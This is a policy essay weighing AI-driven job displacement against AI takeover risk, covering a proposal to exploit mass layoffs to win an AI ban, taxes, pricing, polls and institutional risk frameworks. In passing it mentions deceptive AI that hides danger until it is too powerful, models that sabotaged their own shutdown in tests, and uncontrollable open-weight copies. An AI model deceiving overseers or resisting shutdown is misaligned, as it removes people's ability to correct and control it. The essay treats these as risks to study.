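Job losses might reduce takeover risk by turning the public against AI. Sterri and Skjelbred propose using them to win a lasting international ban on research into advanced AI. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had suggested using AI accidents for the same purpose, but Sterri and Skjelbred argue that companies can dismiss a small accident as a glitch, and a large one may come too late. A deceptive system might also cause no accidents until it was too powerful to stop.

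Their alternative works like this:

1. AI replaces workers quickly, in many occupations and countries at once.
2. The workers see a common threat instead of blaming themselves for failing to retrain.
3. Unions, joined by business owners who also fear losing out, press governments in many countries for limits.
4. Governments freeze AI at a level that can't replace most workers, which also keeps it below the level that could threaten humanity.

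The plan depends on jobs disappearing quickly, because if they disappear slowly, some workers find new ones and governments can calm the rest with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," and suggest that campaigners may therefore have to support faster automation in the short run and oppose basic incomes, labour protections and taxes on AI.

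The plan's proponents acknowledge that letting people suffer for an uncertain benefit is ethically dubious. They defend it by pointing out that society usually lets firms replace workers with machines, because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. But that justification doesn't apply here, because the plan is to freeze AI before those benefits arrive. Unlike an ordinary employer, the proponents also treat the workers' suffering as useful.

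The plan could make other dangers worse. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that mass unemployment might leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI, bring authoritarian governments to power, and increase the risk of war. Authoritarian or hostile governments would be less likely to agree on a ban, so the unrest could prevent the cooperation it was supposed to produce.

Another objection is that AI might become dangerous before it has displaced many workers. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that developers need huge investments, and investors will want profitable products first. This is only partly reassuring, because investors can fund a company for years on the promise of future profits, and a developer can use a powerful system in its own research before selling it to anyone.

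A ban won by workers might also stop alignment research, if the public didn't distinguish it from research that makes AI more capable. The plan also needs one group to speed up automation while another wins the trust of the people it harms. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that this could fail if the strategy became public, which is a problem because they have published it in a journal.

Workers may not want the ban the plan needs. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press report on an October 2026 poll, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) quote Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is losing his job to self-driving trucks. A law requiring a human driver would address that worry without slowing research on advanced AI.

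There is also little evidence so far that fear for jobs changes what people want from government. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults different forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but hardly changed their support for retraining or a basic income. However, the study only tested reactions to forecasts, and people who actually lose their jobs may react very differently.

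Campaigners for limits on AI can already find public support without waiting for mass unemployment or encouraging it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found strong support for regulating AI in seven countries, with no significant difference between occupations. Support was higher among people who considered AI a high risk. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another survey, in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

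### How much the links could matter

Suppose mass displacement has a 40 per cent chance of happening, and the chance of an AI takeover is 15 per cent if it happens and 10 per cent if it doesn't. These figures are invented, like all the others in this example. The total risk of takeover is

0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 10% = 12%

If a policy halves the chance of mass displacement to 20 per cent, the total risk of catastrophe falls to 11 per cent. The benefit is small because displacement adds only 5 points of risk, and the policy prevents displacement in only a fifth of possible futures. Even preventing mass displacement entirely would leave a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe.

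The result changes if displacement has no effect on takeover, or if it makes takeover less likely because the public demands limits on AI.

| Effect of displacement on takeover | Takeover risk with displacement | Takeover risk without it | Total risk now | Total risk if displacement is half as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the risk | 15% | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| No effect | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
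| Lowers the risk | 10% | 15% | 13% | 14% |

The first row also assumes that displacement causes the extra risk. A third factor, such as AI's capabilities, might cause both. Suppose AI has an even chance of becoming able to do most jobs. If it does, mass displacement has a 70 per cent chance and takeover a 16 per cent chance. If it doesn't, the chances are 10 and 8 per cent. Suppose also that displacement itself has no effect on takeover. These figures still give a 40 per cent chance of displacement overall, with a takeover risk of 15 per cent if it happens and 10 per cent if it doesn't. But if a government halved displacement by subsidising wages, the total takeover risk would stay at 12 per cent unless the government also did something about the AI.

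Researchers could find that highly automated industries have more trouble with misaligned AI and still not know whether keeping more workers would have helped. This uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reduce takeover risk by protecting jobs.

The same approach can be used to estimate how much it matters that better alignment speeds up displacement. In the first row of the table, suppose alignment research cuts the takeover risk by a third, whether or not displacement happens, but also raises the chance of mass displacement from 40 to 60 per cent. The total takeover risk then falls from 12 to about 8.7 per cent, compared with 8 per cent if displacement had not become more likely. On these figures, the extra displacement cancels less than a fifth of the benefit. The calculation doesn't include the harm to workers, which is much larger.

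### Policies that affect both risks

A policy aimed at one risk can leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

| Policy | Likely effect on displacement | Likely effect on takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
| Slower deployment while research continues | Delays it | Uncertain, because a sudden release may follow |
| Tax on consumers' use of AI | Little direct effect, but pays for support | Little direct effect |
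| Required human checking | Slows it and keeps some experts in work | Lowers it if the checks are thorough |
| Lower AI prices | Speeds it up | Probably raises it through wider use |
| Public shares in AI profits | Makes it less harmful | Could raise it if voters oppose limits |

Slower deployment gives workers time to find other jobs and researchers time to study AI before firms depend on it. However, Sterri and Skjelbred warn that investors could keep funding research during a ban on deployment. The longer the ban lasted, the more capable the unreleased systems would become, and the more firms could earn by getting it lifted. Once it ended, society might face sudden mass layoffs caused by AI that nobody had tested gradually in ordinary use. Slowing the development of more capable systems avoids this problem but is harder to enforce. Catalini, Hui and Wu call slowing automation a futile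 goal because firms and countries have strong reasons to continue. That seems too pessimistic about a few large developers, whom governments can find and regulate more easily than millions of employers.

Whether a tax discourages both displacement and reckless use of AI depends on who pays it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a token tax charged as a percentage of each customer's bill. A 10 per cent tax on $1 of tokens would raise 10 cents, and the money would go to the country where the customer lives. This would help countries that use AI but have no large AI companies of their own.

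The tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid distorting how businesses produce things. A person who chats with an AI assistant would pay it, but an insurer that replaced its claims handlers with AI would not. The proposal could help pay for unemployment benefits but would do little to prevent unemployment. By contrast, employers would pay the tax on each automated task that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour.

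Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to count the tokens. If the count proved unreliable, the government would charge a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model. Firms could still avoid the tax by running open models on their own computers. The paper suggests research into monitoring hardware and an international register of advanced chips to catch them. The register might reduce takeover risk more than the tax would, because it would help governments find where powerful AI systems could be running.

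Irwin and colleagues also discuss a tax on computing operations, which would be easier to audit. They object that if a developer halved the computing needed for a task, the tax would halve too, even though the AI would replace just as much human work. That is a fair objection if the tax is meant to address displacement. But if the aim is to limit how much computing AI agents can misuse, as with the charge in Pinter's model, taxing computing makes more sense than taxing tokens.

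Either tax could drive AI companies abroad or provoke the countries where they are based. The United States threatened tariffs over European digital services taxes, many of which fell on American companies. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act in groups, since a large market is harder to threaten than a small one.

Requiring humans to check AI's work is the most promising policy for both risks. In the power station example, a compulsory check would raise the firm's cost of using AI from $6,000 to $16,000. AI would still be cheaper than having engineers write the program, so some engineers would lose work, but others would be paid to check the program. Doing these checks would help preserve the experience that future checks depend on. A rule that only required a signature would achieve much less, because a firm could hire one person to approve everything. Regulators could test the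 checkers by planting known errors and counting how many the checkers found.

AI companies could also consider the social costs when they set their prices. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, study a company with a monopoly on AI that can replace workers. An ordinary monopolist sets its price by Lerner's rule:

(price − cost) / price = 1 / ε

Here ε measures how sharply demand falls when the price rises. Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 with a number that reflects the company's other aims. The number is smaller if the company wants more people to benefit from AI, and larger if it wants to avoid sudden falls in wages.

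They apply the formula to 525 American occupations, assuming that AI can do each job for half the cost of a worker. A company interested only in profit would at first charge about 32 per cent above cost. One that also cared about general welfare would charge about 15 per cent. A company that also wanted to avoid disrupting the labour market would charge about 33 per cent above cost for AI that replaces low-paid workers and 15 per cent for AI that replaces the highest-paid. As workers moved to other jobs, its markup would end up at 20 per cent regardless of which workers the AI replaces.

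Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a socially minded AI company should usually charge less than a profit-seeking one, except perhaps at first. They also argue against taxing AI where its sellers face little competition, since high prices already limit its use. Protecting low-paid jobs is a poor way to help poor households, because the average American cashier lives in a household near the middle of the income distribution and many of the poorest households have no earnings to protect.

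They limit their conclusions to AI that is well aligned or too narrow to be an existential danger. Suppose AI costs $50 per unit of work to provide, and a profit-seeking monopolist charges $66. Ignoring distribution and disruption, the best price for society is $50. If each unit also adds $10 of expected harm from misaligned AI, the best price rises to $60. If the harm is more than $16, even the monopolist charges too little, and a tax would help. Nobody can measure this harm accurately, but leaving it out of the calculation treats it as zero.

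Public shares in AI profits, a form of universal basic capital, would let people benefit from the systems that replaced them. The idea is also popular. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that when a survey asked Americans who should own robots and AI systems, the most common answer was every citizen, in equal shares. Even more people wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. As a response to job losses, though, Americans preferred a guaranteed job to a basic income.

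Shares would also give voters a reason to want AI to advance quickly. Suppose a household receives $10,000 a year from AI profits, and a new safety rule would reduce those profits by a fifth. The household would lose $2,000 a year and might vote against politicians who supported the rule. A household with no shares would lose nothing. Sterri and Skjelbred's argument adds to this worry, because people who receive a good income from AI have less reason to join a movement against it.

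The shareholders would still be exposed to an AI takeover, and a secure income might make some of them more cautious because they would have more to lose. If the government's payments rose with profits, they would keep up with the economy, but every delay in AI development would cost the shareholders money. A fixed payment would give them no direct stake in faster AI. A public fund could reduce this conflict between income and caution by saving part of its earnings in good years to keep payments steady during a pause.

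## Whether attention to one risk crowds out the other

A parliament could set up a public fund for displaced workers and also make developers test their AI systems for hidden goals. But parliaments, journalists and research funders have limited time, so work on one risk might leave less time for the other. Most people who complain about this think extinction is getting too much attention.

The complaint grew louder in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, published a resignation post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions learned that leading AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, 20 per cent or more. Within days, Albergotti warned in a column for the news site Semafor, *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (2026), that anyone who blindly believed such predictions would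 miss real risks, including economic destabilisation as AI changes how people work.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a milder version of the complaint in an interview with Axios, *Wharton's Mollick* (Mills, 2026). He thinks people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but says existential risk is "stealing all the attention" from effects that are certain to come. He wants policies that encourage firms to use AI to help workers rather than replace them. He also said most chief executives he talks to don't want to replace all their staff, because doing so wouldn't give them a competitive advantage. This is only mildly reassuring, because in the layoff-trap model firms automate more than is good for any of them, whatever their executives prefer.

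The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and people to keep control of it. If so, inequality, concentrated power and job losses in particular occupations matter more than a takeover. They also object to limiting access to powerful models as a way to prevent a takeover, because that would concentrate power in a few companies. By their account, work on one risk can worsen the other as well as delay a response to it. But slow adoption would also make sudden mass displacement less likely, so their forecast is partly a reason to worry less about both risks.

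### Is it a distraction?

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the complaint as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets AI companies steer those debates towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract people from the harm AI is doing now.

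The evidence that talk of extinction drives investment in AI is weak. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while people were talking about extinction, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. AI executives signed a well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk, but so did many academics and others with no AI company to promote. Even if talk of extinction does attract investment, the extra money could also pay for work on present harms.

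One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk from AI. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but this part of it is sound. It shows only that nobody has proved that attention to one risk distracts from the other, so the distraction may still exist.

The argument also fits displacement less well than it fits biased software or faked images, which are already causing harm. Mass displacement, like a takeover, is mostly a forecast, and the early evidence on jobs is mixed. Anyone who ignores takeover because it is speculative would have to ignore a collapse in labour's share of income too.

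People who want to discuss nearer risks also disagree about which ones to discuss. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), a column by the economics writer Duncan Weldon, leaves extinction aside after two paragraphs and turns to a financial crash. The largest computing companies look set to invest about $800 billion in 2026, and Weldon worries that so much spending in one industry endangers the whole economy. Earlier in the year, investors had sold shares in software firms because they feared AI would work well enough to harm those firms. A crash would probably slow displacement by AI for a while, but people would still lose their jobs because their employers had run out of money.

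### When a small chance of a permanent loss should come first

People who put AI takeover first usually appeal to the risk-management rule that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. The philosopher Huw Price makes this argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. He also asks why we shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and about the connections between them.

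His rule says only that we shouldn't ignore takeover. Putting it ahead of displacement requires a further claim, that a small chance of an irreversible loss outweighs a large chance of a recoverable one. The usual way to compare them is

expected loss = chance of the disaster × size of the loss

Suppose mass displacement has a 60 per cent chance and would take the equivalent of four years of good life from each person now alive before governments put things right. Suppose also that a takeover that kills everyone has a 2 per cent chance and would take 40 years from each person. These figures are invented. The last column of the table adds ten future generations, each as large as today's population and living for 80 years.

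| | Chance | Expected loss per living person, ignoring future generations | Expected loss per living person, including ten future generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass displacement | 60% | 2.4 years | 2.4 years |
| Takeover that kills everyone | 2% | 0.8 years | 16.8 years |

If only living people count, displacement is the bigger problem unless the chance of such a takeover is above 6 per cent. If future generations count too, that threshold falls to about 0.3 per cent. So the argument relies heavily on a view about future generations. Jones's case for spending at least 1 per cent of GDP on reducing existential risk doesn't need that view, but he asked whether the spending was worthwhile, not whether it should come before help for workers.

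The argument also needs an estimate of the probability of a takeover. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to calculate one. In an often-cited survey, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction from human-level AI at 5 per cent. Using that figure and leaving out future generations, the expected loss from a takeover is 2 years, close enough to the 2.4 from displacement that another survey could easily reverse the order.

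Not knowing the probability of an AI takeover is no reason to treat it as zero. But if enough future generations are counted, even a one-in-a-billion chance would justify putting takeover first, and the same argument would work for any catastrophe someone could imagine. The argument is much more convincing when there is independent evidence that the danger is real. Tests in which AI models sabotaged their own shutdown are some evidence of that, though they don't show how likely a takeover is.

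The best way to divide a budget depends on how much of each loss the money would prevent. A programme for workers that halved the loss from displacement would save 1.2 years per person. Including future generations, a safety programme would save 1.7 years if it cut the chance of takeover by a tenth, but only 0.8 if it cut the chance by a twentieth. A government could therefore accept that takeover is the larger risk and still prevent more loss by spending on workers.

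The remaining assumption, that people would recover from displacement, is the most doubtful. Suppose one in twenty waves of mass displacement left people permanently powerless, and this halved the value of life for the next ten generations. The expected loss from displacement would then rise by 12 years to 14.4, nearly as much as from takeover. Anyone who accepts the argument for worrying about takeover should then worry, for the same reason, about markets leaving people permanently powerless. The priority in labour policy would also shift from cushioning the next round of layoffs to preserving people's ability to reverse the process later.

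This arithmetic matters little if attention to one risk doesn't reduce attention to the other, because a government could then work on both.

### Testing the claim on the public

The most direct evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were, and how serious they would be.

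Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. In the first experiment, people who read the headlines instead rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. The second experiment weakly suggested distraction, as ratings of how serious immediate harms would be fell by 0.4 points out of 10, but this fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment repeated the measurement and found no effect. Participants considered immediate harms, which included job losses, more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

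The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about everything else, but they are weaker evidence about attention. People can raise one rating without lowering another, but a legislative committee that spends a day on rogue AI can't spend that day on unemployment insurance. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with the coverage of September 2026. A review of research on how people see AI, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, regulation and institutional agendas.

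Polls suggest that worries about AI taking jobs and about AI ending humanity have been growing together. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 71 per cent of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Gallup (2026) also reported rising concern about jobs. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with that concern rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives barely moved. A better test would be to follow the same people over time and check whether those who became more worried about extinction became less worried about jobs.

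An Associated Press poll published in October, after the panic, found no sign that people had stopped treating jobs as a priority. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half gave that answer for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer did for competing with China, so respondents were not simply calling everything important.

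Survey questions that force a choice rank people's worries more clearly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. Neither answer covers a company that lawfully replaces its staff with AI, so we can't tell from this question where job losses would rank.

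The exact percentages deserve some caution, because Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found that they depend a good deal on the wording of the question. When a Pew survey offered a middle answer, 37 per cent of people chose it. In all five surveys, though, more Americans were negative about AI than positive.

Extinction may even hold the public's attention less well than job loss does. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 paper, tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. That test came before the panic, and messages about existential risk might do better now. Still, campaigners who want action on takeover seem to have a reason to talk about jobs as well.

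### What the economists asked for

Two months before the panic, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a joint statement organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. Within days it had nearly 2,000 signatories from the political left and right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

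The four-sentence statement warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks including "large-scale job displacement". It asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people (quoted in MIT Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). It doesn't mention a tax, a basic income or any other particular policy, which probably helps explain why people who disagree about all of these could sign it.

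The statement also doesn't mention AI that escapes human control. Its scope is narrow, but many of its supporters have wider concerns. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists to warn about rogue AI, signed it. In ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), he called for democratic choices instead of "letting market forces play out". Cunningham works at the AI evaluator METR, and Korinek was on leave at Anthropic. For these people at least, concern about one risk hasn't replaced concern about the other.

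The economist Daron Acemoglu, another signatory, wants to "redirect AI" so that it works for workers and society. Both he and Mollick assume that somebody can choose the direction. Firms now choose it, mostly according to what is profitable, so he is in effect asking governments to change what is profitable. That would take sustained political attention, which a short statement with many signatures is less likely to produce than a brief burst of interest.

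### Should safety researchers work on jobs?

Even if the public can worry about both risks at once, each researcher has to choose what to work on. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, argue that AI safety researchers have focused too much on misuse and existential risk. They suggest that the greatest immediate risk may be the loss of agency and economic dignity at work.

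Hazra and colleagues reply to the view that safety research should deal only with catastrophes by citing Kasirzadeh's accumulative route to catastrophe. They suggest that falling prosperity, weaker education and unequal access to AI could be part of it. This is a fair reason to include displacement in the field, but it doesn't show that displacement should come first. That would require comparing the chance of a catastrophe by this route with the chance of a takeover, which they don't attempt.

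Their recommendations are also poorly suited to the people they address. They call for better unemployment insurance and retraining, royalties for writers and artists whose work trains AI, compulsory watermarks on AI-generated content, and a larger role for workers in lobbying. Most of this is work for legislators and unions. A researcher who can detect hidden goals in a neural network has no special skill in designing unemployment insurance, and moving her to that project would probably hurt both kinds of work.

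Hazra and colleagues want researchers to build AI with open data and open weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone could then download and run) because this would weaken the largest companies. Open weights could also make takeover more likely, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. If the model turned out to have dangerous goals, nobody could switch off every copy. Competition among suppliers might be good for workers and customers, as Rajan argued, so reducing one risk could increase the other, a conflict the paper doesn't discuss.

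Safety researchers are better placed to help where the risks overlap, because they already have the skills needed. They could measure which jobs AI can do reliably, since reliability determines whether firms replace people. They could also identify the jobs whose loss would leave fewer people able to check AI.

### How institutions classify the two risks

Who has to act on a risk depends partly on how official documents classify it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired with the backing of more than 30 governments and international organisations, covers both risks. It classes loss of control as a malfunction and effects on the labour market as a systemic risk, with malicious use as its third category. The report summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations, so including displacement does not oblige anyone to act on it.

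The European Union's rules treat the two risks very differently. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Developers who follow the code must always consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Labour displacement is not on that list, but the code also tells developers to look for other systemic risks, such as risks to economic security and risks from concentration of power. A developer could count mass unemployment as a risk to economic security, but one who left it out would be hard to fault.

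The AI Act does protect workers in another way, by classing AI as high-risk if employers use it to decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss. AI that an insurer used to choose which 40 of its 400 claims handlers to dismiss would have to meet strict requirements. This part of the law would not apply if the insurer instead dismissed all 400 after buying AI that did their work.

Company frameworks are narrower still. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Displacement could well be severe, but it happens over months or years and governments can respond, so it does not meet the last criterion unless it becomes permanent. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covers dangerous misuse, automated AI research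 and models that might undermine human control, and it also has no threshold for job losses.

Anthropic's 2025 policy called for stronger safeguards once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The concern was that AI research might then speed up beyond anyone's control, not that researchers would lose their jobs, so the ability to replace every accountant would not by itself have triggered the same safeguards.

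| | Loss of control | Labour displacement | Who must act on displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | A malfunction | A systemic risk | Nobody in particular |
| EU code of practice | Developers must always assess it | No entry of its own | Developers, if they judge it systemic |
| Company frameworks | Thresholds or research on related abilities | No threshold | Nobody within the framework |

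In practice this leaves displacement to national governments, through tax, benefits and employment law. That division makes sense for ordinary layoffs. OpenAI can test whether a model helps people make a virus before releasing it, but it can't know whether an insurer in Ohio will use the model to replace staff or to settle claims faster. It also has no power to tax the insurer or support claims handlers who lose their jobs. Most governments already have a labour ministry, a benefits system and a statistics agency, but far fewer have a body that can test AI for dangerous goals. These existing institutions are also a reason to doubt that extra spending on takeover risk would leave workers with nobody looking after their interests.

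Developers have information that governments need. They can see which tasks customers hand over to AI, and how often people still check the results, long before any of this appears in employment figures. Anthropic has published some of this information since 2025 in its *Economic Index*, but as a voluntary research project, separate from its safety policy. A law could require all large developers to publish comparable figures at little cost.

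Dividing the work between labour ministries and AI developers is less effective for changes that might become permanent. If AI took over most of a country's auditing, the labour ministry would record thousands of lost jobs and offer retraining. The AI developers would record no breach of their frameworks, because no threshold in them mentions auditors. Neither would be responsible for finding out whether enough people could still check the country's accounts and what the AI systems were doing with its money.
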